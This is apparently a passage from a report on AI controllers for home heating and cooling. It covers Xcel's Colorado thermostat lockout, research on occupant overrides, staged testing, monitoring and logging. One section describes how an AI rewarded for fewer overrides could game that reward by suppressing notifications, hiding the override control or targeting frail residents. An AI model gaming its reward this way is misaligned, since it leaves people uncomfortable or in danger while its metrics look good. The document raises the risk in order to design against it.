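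The customers had joined AC Rewards, a voluntary programme that pays $100 for enrolling and $25 a year. In return, Xcel may adjust their thermostats on hot summer days. 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* reports that the rules on Xcel's website let customers opt out at any time except in rare system emergencies. Xcel used that exception that day for the first time in the programme's six years because of an unexpected power plant outage in Pueblo, combined with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning.

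A programme rule caused the lockout, and neither news report suggests that an AI made the decision. But an AI that controls a fleet would work under the same kind of rule, so someone has to decide in advance whether occupants can refuse its commands.

The reports of 88 °F are hard to explain by the lock alone, because a thermostat locked at 79 °F should start the air conditioner when the room reaches that temperature. Some homes may have had a higher setpoint, a weak air conditioner or a hot room far from the thermostat. Whatever the cause, the limit on the setpoint did not limit the indoor temperature, and the lock prevented occupants from correcting it.

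A year earlier, the consultancy Guidehouse had suggested in its *AC Rewards Program Evaluation* (2021) that Xcel consider a temperature threshold, if it did not already have one, and keep events to four hours or less. The evaluation covered the 2020 season, when Xcel called 15 events of four or six hours and raised setpoints by 4 °F (2.2 °C). In April 2022 Xcel's Colorado subsidiary promised closer analysis of setpoints and thresholds. Guidehouse also recommended marketing that promoted customers' control of their devices, which makes a little-known emergency exception harder to defend.

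Some of the people affected had not knowingly agreed to a lock. The man in the first report was in his partner's home and did not know that Xcel could lock the thermostat. A week later, Denver7 reported that another customer denied having joined the programme or received its payments. A third, who had joined an older Xcel programme a decade before, thought her air conditioner had failed and paid $99 for a service call. A signed enrolment form therefore does not establish that everyone in the home has consented, and the operator's records may be wrong.

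Afterwards, an Xcel vice president said that more events were possible and agreed that the company should communicate better. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reports over 6,300 new AC Rewards participants in the first nine months of the year. It does not mention the lockout or give the number of customers who left, so it does not show whether the event damaged the programme.

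The current enrolment page, which the software company EnergyHub runs for Xcel, says customers can opt out of "any event, any time". It mentions no exception for emergencies, but Xcel may not have dropped the rule. According to the Center for Energy and Environment, Xcel's programme for businesses in Minnesota allows unlimited opt-outs from "voluntary" events, so other events may be compulsory. During another spell of heat and high demand in August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) publicly asked customers to set their thermostats to 78 °F or higher.

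### How often people override

Most thermostat programmes let people leave an event, partly because this makes them much more willing to enrol (Tomat, Vellei and colleagues, 2022, *Understanding patterns of thermostat overrides after demand response events*). Researchers can therefore measure how often people leave.

The largest of these studies, *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (2021), covers 6,389 North American thermostats in the summer of 2019. A typical event began around 3 p.m. and lasted three hours, and the override rate was 12.9%. The strongest predictors were how often people normally changed their setpoint, the outdoor temperature, the event's length and people's earlier experience with demand response. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), based on about 5,000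 US households, adds indoor temperature and housing type to these predictors. Past overrides also predicted further ones.

The evidence on event length is mixed. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (Kane and Sharma, 2019) cites a Massachusetts pilot in which up to 30% of participants overrode or opted out of an eight-hour event, compared with 10% for a three-hour one. But *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response* (2022) analysed 403 thermostats in a Southern California Edison programme and found that about 15% of participants left each event regardless of its length. The Massachusetts comparison covers an unusually wide range of lengths. Since the North American study and the Alaskan trial described earlier also found that length mattered, planners should expect more overrides in long events.

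These rates understate how many people interfere with an event because they count only overrides made during it. Tomat and colleagues point out that customers who know about an event a day ahead can change their setpoint before it starts. When the event ends, the thermostat then returns to the temperature they chose instead of their normal schedule.

A low opt-out rate can also mean that few people knew about the event. In Guidehouse's surveys after three Colorado events, only 44% of respondents knew that one had taken place. Of those who knew, 44% had opted out, which is about 20% of all respondents if nobody opted out unknowingly. Most of those who opted out had noticed the event from the temperature, so discomfort may have made them aware of it. Better notification would therefore not necessarily have raised the overall rate to 44%.

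### What overrides cost the grid

A demand response programme improves reliability only if it reduces demand when supply is short. Planners measure this as effective load carrying capability, the share of a resource's nominal capacity that they can count on to prevent shortages. In the Southern California programme, overrides reduced the estimate from 34% to 25% of nominal capacity.

Overrides also halved the energy savings, even though only about 15% of participants left each event. The losses grew each hour, and in the last hour overrides led to more cooling than if no one had participated. The example house shows how a few overrides can do this, although it involves heating instead of cooling.

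Suppose a three-hour event lowers the house's setpoint from 20 to 18.9 °C. The heat pump stays off for about 50 minutes, then draws 1.26 kW to hold the lower temperature, and the house saves the 1.3 kWh calculated earlier over the event. If the resident turns the thermostat back to 20 °C after an hour, the heat pump runs at its full 2 kW for more than an hour and a half, instead of its normal 1.33 kW, and the saving falls to 0.1 kWh.

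Suppose that 15% of a fleet of such houses do this. In the second hour, each of the other houses saves only 0.07 kW, while each house that overrides uses 0.67 kW more than normal, so the fleet draws slightly more power than it would have without the event. Over all three hours, the overrides reduce the fleet's energy saving by only about 14%, but nearly all of the remaining saving comes in the first hour.

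That 14% is close to the North American study's result, where the share of the power reduction lost was of the same order as the override rate. The Californian loss of half is much larger. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How* (Méndez, Meier and colleagues, 2026) also cites research in which direct-control programmes lost nearly half of their potential to overrides. A new programme should therefore measure its own losses in each hour before it promises capacity to the grid.

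*Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* (Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty, 2026) explains that the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) can count its thermostat programme as a capacity resource only at the reduction it achieves in the weakest hour of a four-hour period. In four-hour events in 2024, the average reduction was 1.32 kW per home in the best hour and 0.34 kW in the worst. Overrides caused only part of this difference, because air conditioners also restart once a home has warmed to the new setpoint.

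### Who bears the discomfort

Automation can save energy with few overrides, but the discomfort falls mainly on people who are at home. In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) tested a feature that raises cooling setpoints by 1 to 4 °F (0.6 to 2.2 °C) when electricity is expensive. They randomly encouraged some smart thermostat owners in Ontario to activate a software update that included the feature, and analysed 2,133 thermostats.

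Among households that activated the feature, air conditioners ran about 44 minutes less during the six peak hours, a drop of 88%. The researchers measured discomfort as the difference between the indoor temperature and the household's usual setpoint, counting only hours in which a sensor detected motion. Average discomfort rose by 0.20 to 0.25 °F. Homes where people were usually present during the day accounted for most of the increase. About two-thirds of the sample saved energy with no increase in discomfort.

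If those two-thirds had no increase, the others averaged an increase of 0.6 to 0.75 °F (0.3 to 0.4 °C). That is still small, but people who stay at home during the day are likely to include retired people, parents with babies and people who are ill. Some of them are more vulnerable to heat.

Few people turned the feature off. Households overrode their thermostats on about 5% of summer days, rising to over 6% when it was warmer than 80 °F (27 °C) outdoors. They could also set the feature's strength from 1 to 5, where 1 effectively disabled it. This suggests people will accept automation if it makes small changes and lets them refuse. It does not show that they would accept a locked thermostat, or the larger temperature rises some people reported in Colorado. The participants had also volunteered to share their data, so they may have been unusually comfortable with automation.

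### Whether to lock events in an emergency

One reason to let occupants leave a demand response event without penalty is that the utility cannot know their circumstances. An occupant may have a fever, a visiting grandparent or a failing air conditioner, and can leave without explaining why. The option to leave also keeps participation voluntary throughout the event, including for occupants who never signed the contract.

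Overrides are most common in hot weather, when the grid is most likely to be short of power. If the shortage leads to rotating blackouts, other households lose all their cooling and the power for their refrigerators and medical equipment. A few uncomfortable hours in enrolled homes could do less harm than those blackouts.

Figures from Sacramento allow a rough estimate of how much the lock in Colorado could have helped. SMUD's events reduced demand by an average of 0.74 kW per home after overrides, so 22,000 homes would provide about 16 MW if occupants could override. A lock would have added about 2 MW if overrides had removed 13% of the potential reduction, or 16 MW if they had removed half. At about 3 kW per home, the added reduction equals the demand of 800 to 5,400 homes, which the utility might otherwise have had to disconnect.

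The estimate is rough because Colorado homes may differ from those in Sacramento. It suggests that the lock affected 22,000 households to reduce demand by an amount that would have kept power on for at most about a quarter as many. A lock can be justified when blackouts are imminent and no locked home gets dangerously hot, but not as a routine way to improve a programme's performance.

A lock can also weaken the programme by discouraging people from joining. In Southern California, preventing every override would have raised the reliability contribution from 25% to 34% of nominal capacity, but that gain would disappear if the lock reduced enrolment by more than about a quarter. Guidehouse's interviews with other utilities found that fear of losing control was the biggest barrier to enrolment, but the interviews did not measure how many people would refuse a programme with an emergency lock.

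### Between a free exit and a lock

In Colorado, each thermostat could have ended the event automatically by resuming cooling when the hottest occupied room reached the health-based limit, such as the 26 °C chosen earlier. It should then hold that temperature until the emergency is over, because returning to the normal setpoint would require full power. The limit has to be stored in the thermostat so that it works without the utility's server. Carrier, a manufacturer of heating and cooling equipment, already lets customers set their own range for event adjustments and still override them.

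Xcel already keeps a medical register, which it uses to offer rebates on backup batteries, according to Denver7's *Xcel Energy offers backup battery rebates and advanced shutoff notices* (2026). It could exclude everyone on that register from locked events. But the register misses guests, people who have not applied and people who have only recently become ill. A locked event therefore also needs an emergency override that works immediately, without proof or approval, so that nobody has to wait in a hot room. The utility can look into frequent use afterwards.

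Some programs allow overrides but give customers a reason to avoid them. Google's terms for thermostat customers in British Columbia warn that customers who override may lose a reward. SMUD offered some customers cheaper electricity for most of the summer in exchange for an extra $0.50 per kWh during events, which they could still override. Their reductions were 34% larger than those of other participants, but this does not establish that the price caused the difference, because SMUD had chosen mainly customers whose existing habits would save them money on this tariff. The scheme also cost SMUD more per customer.

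At SMUD's price, running a 3 kW air conditioner through an event costs an extra $1.50 an hour. Poor households may stay hot to avoid a charge that wealthy ones can ignore. If opt-outs are instead capped at a fixed number per summer, a family could use them up in June and have none left for the hottest day in August. Neither the charge nor the cap should apply once a home reaches its health-based temperature limit.

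An emergency lock on overrides should have its own question on the enrolment form, and a customer who declines it should still be able to join the ordinary programme. Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-24* (2019) describes terms under which customers in South Dakota lost their $75 sign-up credit if they left within 12 months. A customer who first learns about the lock during an emergency should be able to leave without such a penalty. A utility does not have to suspend overrides in an emergency. The terms of a Kentucky programme run by EnergyHub allow the utility to skip the advance notice in an emergency but still let customers override whenever they want.

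If 10,000 homes each have a 13% chance of overriding, the operator should forecast about 1,300 overrides. If the decisions are independent, the actual number will usually be within about 70 of that, so individual choice adds little uncertainty in a large fleet. The danger is a shared cause, such as extreme heat or a news story about locked thermostats, which can raise the override rate everywhere at once.

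The programme operator can forecast overrides by hour and temperature, promise the grid operator only the reduction it expects to remain, and keep a reserve for unusual days. If overrides remove 13% of the reduction, enrolling 15% more homes makes up for them. If they remove half, the programme needs twice as many homes, so shorter or gentler events may be cheaper.

SMUD staggers start times instead of calling every home at once. On one day in 2025, it also tried to match the event to households, using records of earlier events to give shorter slots to homes whose savings had faded. The reduction in the weakest hour was 0.50 kW per home, the same as in a comparison group that started together, and the average reduction was smaller. This was only one event, and the comparison group was imperfect. Staggering worked better in four-hour events in 2024, when it raised the reduction in the weakest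 hour from 0.34 to 0.48 kW but lowered the average from 0.70 to 0.54 kW.

### Why fewer overrides is a bad target for an AI

An engineer who sees these losses may want to give the AI a reward such as:

reward = payment for reduced demand − penalty × number of overrides

The penalty for overrides is meant to make the AI choose comfortable temperatures. But because it counts only overrides and not discomfort itself, the AI can also increase its reward by making overrides less likely while the homes stay just as uncomfortable.

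An AI may learn different ways to reduce overrides, depending on what it controls. If it manages notifications, it may learn that people are less likely to stop an event they do not know about. If it designs or selects the thermostat's screens, it may favour those that put the override behind more menus or ask for confirmation several times. An AI that controls neither can still choose which homes to use. It may assign the longest events to people who rarely touch their thermostats, including frail people who do not notice the heat or do not know how to respond.

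A complete lock would score highest. Affected customers could not override during the Colorado lockout, so a reward based on overrides would have given the event a perfect score. The override studies do not describe an AI that has learned any of these tactics, but the formula creates an incentive to use them. An AI that did so would be another case of the reward hacking described at the start.

Models that predict overrides create a milder version of the same problem. An operator can use the predictions to give sensitive households gentler events, as Tomat and colleagues recommend, but could also use them to find households that will tolerate almost any event. The operator should therefore check whether the same homes repeatedly get the longest events or the largest temperature changes.

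The AI should have no control over the override button, the notifications or how quickly an override takes effect. Its objective should use room temperatures to measure discomfort, and the hard limits should apply whether or not anyone complains. Engineers can still count overrides to evaluate the programme, as long as a lower count raises neither the AI's reward nor its managers' pay.

### Using overrides as evidence of a bad setting

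Overrides provide useful information about occupants' discomfort. In the Ontario data, discomfort rose quickly before people changed their thermostats. Kane and Sharma found that people who made larger changes made them sooner, on average after about 15 minutes for a setpoint change of 8 °F (4.4 °C), compared with about 30 minutes for 2 °F (1.1 °C).

Many manual changes are unrelated to a bad automatic setting. In Kane and Sharma's sample of people living alone, over half of the changes replaced a setting the same person had chosen earlier. About 40% of changes did not increase energy use. Many people also adjusted the thermostat again within an hour, perhaps because they believed a more extreme setting would heat or cool the room faster. An AI that treated each adjustment as a separate complaint would learn the wrong temperature.

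A lack of response is even harder to interpret, because occupants may be comfortable or may not know how to change the settings. Méndez and colleagues classified 1,263 Californian thermostats with data from 2017 to 2025 and found that 63.4% belonged to households that used only the factory schedules and showed little sign of revisiting their settings. Surveys can help, but they need to be compared with surveys from days without an event. When Guidehouse surveyed people on such a day, at least a third still reported a change in comfort.

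For the example house, the programme could interpret its records like this:

| Record | Response |
|---|---|
| The resident raises the heating during an event but rarely does so on ordinary days | Raise the minimum temperature for later events |
| The resident changes the setpoint just as often on ordinary days | Ask about the normal schedule before changing the event settings |
| Several changes within an hour | Treat them as one override and use the last setting |
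| The resident lowers the heating | Do not count it as a complaint of cold |
| The resident raises the heating just before an event | Count it as a possible objection to the event |
| No overrides, but the room is often near its limit | Contact the resident and leave the limit where it is |
| The resident tries to override a locked event | Count the attempt and alert the operator at once |

An override can raise the minimum temperature automatically, but the AI should lower it again only if the resident agrees. Otherwise the AI could make the house a little colder after every month without an override.

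Raising the planned minimum temperature can increase the energy a house saves during demand response if it keeps the resident from overriding. If the resident overrides an hour into each event because 18.9 °C is too cold, the house saves only 0.1 kWh of a possible 1.3 kWh. Raising the minimum to 19.4 °C lowers the possible saving to 0.7 kWh, but if the resident then leaves the thermostat alone, the house saves seven times as much as before.

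## Testing before and after the controller goes live

Testing can catch many bad settings before they make anyone too cold or too hot, whereas an override reveals them only afterward. Tests should begin where a mistake harms nobody, then give the AI control of the real building in steps, with a condition to meet before moving on to each next step.

### Five stages

| Stage | What the AI does | Condition for moving on in the example house |
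|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Controls a simulated house | A winter without an avoidable hour below 18 °C, and a pass in every test in the matrix below |
| Replay | Computes commands from past measurements | At least 95% of hourly temperature predictions within 0.64 °C, on data that played no part in training |
| Running alongside | Computes commands from live measurements, but only logs them | Four weeks with a valid command in 99% of steps, of which the safety filter would have changed fewer than 5% |
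| Limited control | Sets 19.5 to 21 °C by day, on alternate days, under supervision | 30 days of AI control without an unexplained violation, working fallback and overrides, and the resident's agreement |
| Full control | Sets 18.9 to 22 °C day and night | None; monitoring continues as long as the AI runs |

The durations and percentages are judgements, but the 0.64 °C is the larger model error used earlier to calculate the 18.9 °C planned minimum.

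In a replay, the recorded temperatures reflect the old thermostat's commands. Suppose the AI would have switched the heat pump off at one o'clock. The house would have cooled to 17.5 °C by three, but the record shows 20 °C because the thermostat kept the heat pump on. A replay can therefore test short predictions, but not the result of several hours of AI control.

A low average error can also be misleading. When Mulayim and colleagues fitted the model for their RL controller, some settings predicted the temperature more accurately than the ones they chose, but seemed to significantly underestimate the effect of the heating. They noticed this by simulating an hour at full power. In the example house, the same check starting from 20 °C should show a rise of about 0.6 °C at full power and a fall of 1.3 °C with the heating off.

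Running the new controller alongside the old one exposes faults that don't show up in tidy records, such as late readings, mislabelled sensors or a clock that is an hour wrong after the change to summer time. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a similar first stage for a digital twin, a model that receives live data from its building. At first the twin only monitors, while the building management system keeps control of the building. Later the twin suggests setpoints, which the building's ordinary control loops carry out.

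If a controller completes thirty days of limited control without a violation, its true violation rate could still be nearly one day in ten, at 95% confidence. A month is also unlikely to include a price spike, a power cut and a broken sensor, so testers have to create these events.

After later changes, the controller goes back to an earlier stage of testing. A new weight or a retrained network needs simulation again, while a replacement sensor may need only a week of running alongside.

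### What BOPTEST can and cannot show

The standard simulator for the first stage is BOPTEST, which Blum, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) describe in *Building optimization testing framework (BOPTEST) for simulation-based benchmarking of control strategies*. It provides detailed virtual buildings with working conventional controls. The controller under test can take over setpoints or individual pieces of equipment and leave the rest to the built-in controls. It receives only measurements that a real building could supply. BOPTEST calculates the same measures for every controller, including energy cost and discomfort.

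*BOPTEST Overview and Status* (Blum, 2025) lists eight public test buildings. The International Building Performance Simulation Association (IBPSA), which runs the project, added a large office in version 0.9.0 in November 2025 (IBPSA, 2025).

A common test is valuable because a reported saving depends heavily on what the AI replaces. Blum and colleagues cite a study of conventional controls in two climates, in which good practice saved 64 to 67% of energy compared with poor practice but only 12 to 14% compared with average practice. A buyer can ask each supplier for a BOPTEST result against the built-in controller, so that all suppliers are compared with the same baseline under the same conditions.

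The simulated buildings are more predictable than real ones. In 2021, their sensors had no noise or bias, all forecasts were exact, and each building had a single year of weather data. Since version 0.8.0, testers have been able to add three levels of error to temperature and sunshine forecasts. The error model comes from *Quantifying and simulating the weather forecast uncertainty for advanced building control* (2025), which analysed weather data from four cities. Forecasts are still exact by default, and Liebeskind and colleagues used exact forecasts when they compared twelve comfort weights.

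Sensor faults and breakdowns are harder to test. IBPSA's *Virtual Progress Meeting* (2025) reports that in October 2025 sensor noise was the subject of a master's thesis, and a doctoral student planned to study component failures.

BOPTEST can also reward behaviour that would damage equipment. In the 2021 demonstration, an MPC controller saved money partly by running the heat pump at full load for shorter periods. Blum and colleagues call this an idealisation because they set no minimum running time and the model had no start-up losses. A measure of how much a controller moves the equipment was still in development in August 2025.

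Another weakness is that the simulation, in its standard mode, waits for each command, so a controller that takes ten minutes to answer performs as well as one that takes a second. *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (2026) notes that readings also arrive without any delay. The researchers had built their controller for a competition that did not score air quality. BOPTEST does, so they had to add a minimum airflow and a carbon dioxide control before testing it there. The controller could have scored well in the competition without either.

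Testers can fill some of the gaps by placing a small program between BOPTEST and the controller to freeze readings, delay them or drop commands. The simulator's local controllers still receive the true values, so this tests the AI and its filter but not a fallback inside the simulator. EnergyPlus, another building simulator, has built-in models of sensor and thermostat faults.

### The test matrix

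Each test below starts at 20 °C inside the example house and 0 °C outdoors, with the AI in control, unless the table gives other conditions. The tester runs all seven in simulation. During limited control, the tester repeats the ones that are safe in a real house, for example by unplugging the router or sending the controller a false price.

| Test | Expected response | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
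| The price rises twentyfold, from €0.30 to €6.00 per kWh, for 24 hours | The house cools to 18.9 °C in about 50 minutes and stays there | Never below 18 °C; the owner gets an alert |
| The main thermometer sticks at 22 °C | The second thermometer disagrees by 2 °C, so the thermostat takes over with the lower reading | Never below 19.5 °C |
| The AI loses its connection at 18.9 °C, just after sending "off" | The command expires and the thermostat takes over | Heating within 15 minutes; never below 18.5 °C |
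| It is −5 °C outdoors, colder than any day in the training data, and the heat pump's efficiency falls to 2.5 | The AI hands over to the thermostat, which runs the heat pump almost continuously | Never below 19 °C; the engineer gets a notice |
| The electrical panel leaves only 0.9 kW for the heat pump | The heat pump uses all 0.9 kW | No gap in heating; an alert at least five hours before the house reaches 18 °C |
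| Power returns after a three-hour outage, with the house at 16.4 °C | The heat pump waits for its stored random delay, then runs at full power under the thermostat | Back at 18 °C within 2 hours 20 minutes; no AI control until its heartbeat has been steady for two hours |
| An operator sets 20 °C during a demand response event that has lowered the house to 18.9 °C | The operator's setpoint stays in force, whatever the AI sends | Heating within five minutes; 20 °C within 1 hour 45 minutes; no change when the event ends |

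At €6.00 per kilowatt-hour, the comfort weight of €0.10 is far too low to keep the heating on, so the price test checks whether the minimum temperature limit does so by itself. If the controller passes, the resident pays about €175 for electricity that day. Alerting the resident is therefore as important as maintaining the temperature, because a resident who can stay elsewhere may prefer a cold house to that bill.

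The stuck-thermometer test needs several versions. If the thermometer sticks at 22 °C when preheating has brought the house to 22 °C, it agrees with the second thermometer at first. With the heating off, the two readings take about 40 minutes to differ by one degree, but the prediction check should raise an alarm after half an hour. If the thermometer sticks while the heating is holding a steady temperature, the frozen reading matches the prediction, so only the second thermometer can expose the fault.

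In the panel test, the house can hold only 13.5 °C with 0.9 kW. It would cool to 18 °C in about five and a half hours, so a controller that plans a day ahead can warn people at the start. The test shows whether the engineers have planned for limits the controller cannot meet.

After the outage, the random delay applies even though the house is already too cold, because the neighbouring houses are too cold as well and would otherwise all start heating at once. Ten more minutes without heating lowers the house's temperature by only 0.2 °C. The tester should restart several devices together, since devices that generate their random numbers from the same starting value will all have the same delay.

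Each test should also run with the AI replaced by a dummy that always sends "off", then by one that always demands full power. If the house stays within its limits both times, the filter and fallback work regardless of what the AI has learned. The simulator can also combine events. Seven tests make 21 pairs, and some pairs are worse than either event alone. For example, if the connection is lost after a price spike, the last command is "off".

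### A month each in an Indiana house

The field test by Mulayim and colleagues shows what simulation leaves out. They tested two controllers in a detached, all-electric house from the 1920s, with 208 m² of floor space, an air-to-air heat pump and electric backup heating. They ran model predictive control in February and March 2023, alternating it with ordinary operation at the occupants' setpoints, and reinforcement learning from 23 January to 23 February 2025. After they removed incomplete days, 23 days remained for each controller and 65 for ordinary operation.

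| | Ordinary operation | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved (95% confidence interval) | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9%) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3%) |
| Estimated share of people dissatisfied with the temperature | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The interval for the difference in savings is very wide, from 25 percentage points in favour of RL to 20 in favour of MPC. The researchers corrected for weather but compared the RL month with ordinary operation two winters earlier. If the house or the occupants' habits changed in between, the measured saving would include the effect of that change.

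Comfort differed more clearly. Practitioners usually accept an estimated 10% of people being dissatisfied, and the estimate under RL was higher. Occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable. They did so three times under RL, once on the second day, when the house was cold and the controller was still adjusting, and twice in mid-February.

Both controllers had a fixed floor that blocked any setpoint below 17 °C. Mulayim and colleagues write that this floor kept the house from reaching unsafe temperatures whatever the controller chose. But 17 °C is one degree below WHO's minimum, and the floor, like the limit in Colorado, applied to the setpoint instead of the room temperature.

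Many of the problems had little to do with the learning algorithm. The RL controller lost about seven days to five interruptions caused by failures of outside software connections or measurement systems. Each failure took half a day to two days of work to fix. Mulayim and colleagues also cite a comparison in a commercial test building, where communication errors often caused controller failures.

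Other problems came from the way the controller was connected to the house. It planned in kilowatts but could send only setpoints, so the heat pump sometimes used much more or less power than planned. The controller measured the temperature in the return air duct, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere and often stopped the heating early. The RL software then learned from these mismatched results.

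The setpoint had hardly varied in the controller's training records, which probably made it harder for the controller to learn how the house responds. By the end of the month, most of the learned values were still changing. The value for solar heating had become negative, which would mean that sunshine cools the house. The weight on the heat pump's energy use had fallen to zero, and the researchers had no clear explanation.

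A lost command harms a controller that keeps learning more than a fixed one, because it learns from a step that never took place. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading each setpoint back from the thermostat and leaving unconfirmed steps out of the training data.

They had little earlier evidence that could have warned them. Previous residential RL tests totaled 43 days across four studies, which lasted 3, 5, 5 and 30 days. Three of the four took place in a laboratory room or a demonstration building. Even with the month of testing in Indiana, the published total is less than one heating season.

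Cost is one reason for the lack of tests. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that another house would need nine days of an engineer's work for model predictive control, or six for reinforcement learning. One day can cost more than $1,000, which is as much as a typical home saves on energy in several years. Five stages of testing by hand would therefore be too expensive for a typical household. A supplier would have to run the simulation once for each type of house, then automate the replay, the side-by-side run and the fault tests in each home.

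### Monitoring in service

The handover triggers described earlier return control to the thermostat for minutes or hours. Withdrawal is a longer step, in which the AI stays off until it has repeated the relevant test stages. For the example house, the thresholds could be:

| Measure | Normal | Withdraw the AI if |
|---|---|---|
| Time below 18 °C, by the second thermometer | None | Any occurs without a known outside cause, such as a power cut |
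| Commands the filter changes or refuses | Under 5% | The share exceeds 10% on three days in a row |
| Automatic fallbacks | At most one a month | Three occur in a week |
| Overrides by the resident | The rate before the AI took over | The rate is at least double for two months in a row, or the resident asks |
| Average prediction error, keeping plus and minus signs | Within 0.02 °C per 15-minute step | It exceeds 0.05 °C for a week |

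By this standard, the five interruptions in Indiana were well above normal. The thresholds can be strict because withdrawing the controller unnecessarily costs only about €1.70 a day in lost savings. Judging overrides takes longer because their number varies by chance. A resident who used to change the thermostat four times a month will change it eight or more times in about one month in twenty, even if nothing is wrong.

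If the filter has not corrected a command for months, the AI may be sending only safe commands, or the filter may have stopped working. Once a month, the software can test the filter by sending a setpoint of 25 °C, which the filter should refuse.

Sensors also need an outside check. A case study of an office building, published by REHVA, the European federation of heating and ventilation associations, found many faults in the building's sensors, so the researchers explored supplementing them with occupants' reports. Complaints should therefore go into the same record as the automatic counts, with the time and room of each complaint.

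### Drift after the building changes

A controller can become less accurate because the building has changed, even if its software hasn't. Suppose the efficiency of the example house's heat pump falls from 3 to 2.5. At the power that used to hold 20 °C, the house ends each 15-minute step 0.06 °C cooler than predicted. This error is too small to trigger a handover, which takes an error of more than 0.2 °C. The weekly average error reveals the problem, because random errors largely cancel out over a week and this one always has the same sign.

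New insulation has the opposite effect. If it cuts the heat loss from 0.2 to 0.15 kW per degree, the house ends each step 0.08 °C warmer than predicted. The engineer can distinguish an error in the heat loss from an error in the heat pump's efficiency by looking at periods with the heating off, when only the heat-loss error remains.

Software that keeps learning can mask drift by adjusting its model until the predictions fit again. The adjusted values may be physically impossible, like the negative solar heating in Indiana. Mulayim and colleagues report that the model's fixed structure kept the controller's behaviour reasonable in that case, but a less constrained model might not. The engineer should set an allowed range for each learned value and keep a frozen copy of the original model for comparison.

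A change of season can matter as much as a change to the building. Mulayim and colleagues later reused their MPC software for cooling in the same house. Setup took only two days because they did not retune the model-fitting code, but the resulting model was too inaccurate for the controller to match its winter savings. A controller that has passed its tests in winter therefore needs a new replay and a period of running alongside the existing controller before its first summer.

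### Logs that can explain an event

Wilden reported in October 2026 that, in one expert's judgement, most utilities could not reconstruct an AI system's actions, but this is not a survey result. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that regulators are also paying attention.

Suppose the AI in the example house tried to switch the heating off at 18.6 °C during a price spike. To explain this afterwards, an investigator would need these entries:

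| Entry | Example at 18:15 | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Readings, with their source and age | 18.6 °C and 18.5 °C from two thermometers, both ten seconds old | Rules out a frozen sensor |
| Forecast and price as received | 0 °C; €6.00 per kWh until 21:00 | Preserves values that the provider may correct later |
| Software version, weights and limits | Version 4.2; €0.10 per Kelvin-hour; no planned minimum | Allows an exact rerun |
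| Proposed command and predicted result | Heat pump off; 18.29 °C at 18:30 | Separates a bad decision from a bad model |
| Filter decision and reason | Changed to 0.52 kW to protect the 18 °C floor | Identifies the limit that applied |
| Command in force, read back from the equipment | 0.52 kW at priority level 14 | Confirms that the command arrived |
| Measured result | 18.41 °C at 18:30 | Tests the filter's model |
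| Alarms and people's actions | Price alert at 18:00; no override | Shows who knew and what they did |

The third entry shows that the planned minimum of 18.9 °C is missing from the settings, perhaps since the last update. Without it, the price outweighed the comfort penalty, and only the filter kept the heating on. A log of temperatures and commands alone would show a house that stayed above 18 °C, so nobody would look for the fault.

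How well an investigator can explain a decision from the log depends on the type of controller. With model predictive control (MPC), the investigator can rerun the calculation and see which objective or limit determined the decision. Rerunning a neural network reproduces the command but doesn't show the reason for it, though the investigator can change one input at a time to find out which ones mattered. A language model may give a different answer when rerun, so the log needs to include the full prompt and the original answer.

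At 20 kilobytes per decision and 96 decisions a day, the log grows by about 0.7 gigabytes a year, so storage is not an obstacle. The building's own controller should keep the log, so that it survives a lost connection, and the AI should be unable to edit it. The resident should know who can read the log, because readers can also tell from it when people are at home.

The owner can test the log before an incident by picking a random hour each month and asking someone who was not on duty to explain the AI's commands during that hour using only the log. If that person has to ask the supplier which software version was running or what price the controller received, the log is missing an entry.

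## Meeting the rules for critical infrastructure

Test records and logs can also serve as evidence for a regulator. Whether a regulator can demand them depends on where the controller operates, what it can affect and how much power it controls. Much of what suppliers cite is advice, and some of the laws are not yet in effect.

| Document | Whom it concerns | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
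| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Suppliers and professional users of certain AI systems | Law, but the duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU guidelines on what counts as high-risk | The same companies | Advice, published as a draft |
| NERC's reliability standards | Companies that own or run the North American high-voltage grid | Binding |
| NERC's papers on AI | The same companies | Advice |
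| British load control licence | Companies that control customers' devices for the grid | Planned; required from March 2028 |
| Ofgem's AI guidance | British energy companies | Advice, alongside binding licence conditions |
| IEC 61508, a standard for protective systems | Designers of protective equipment | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |

The December 2025 guidance from cybersecurity agencies is also advisory. The device rules in Great Britain, Germany and Australia described earlier apply whether or not a controller uses AI.

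### How the EU decides what is high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A system can fall into this class through a list of uses, which includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and heating. The Act lists these components because their failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity, according to its preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*.

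The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. The term now covers parts meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and parts whose failure endangers them. A new provision excludes AI used solely for the non-safety side of tasks such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore can't exclude a product just by calling it an optimiser.

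The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are narrower. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, an infrastructure system is high-risk only if it meets three conditions. Its supplier must intend it as a safety component, it must be used in the operation of one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and a government must have designated its user as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The draft also requires the system to protect the infrastructure directly, and excludes tools that only cut costs or improve efficiency.

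An operator should not rely too heavily on this reading. The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) before the amended definition became law, so a final version may treat optimisers differently. The draft also states that it is not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

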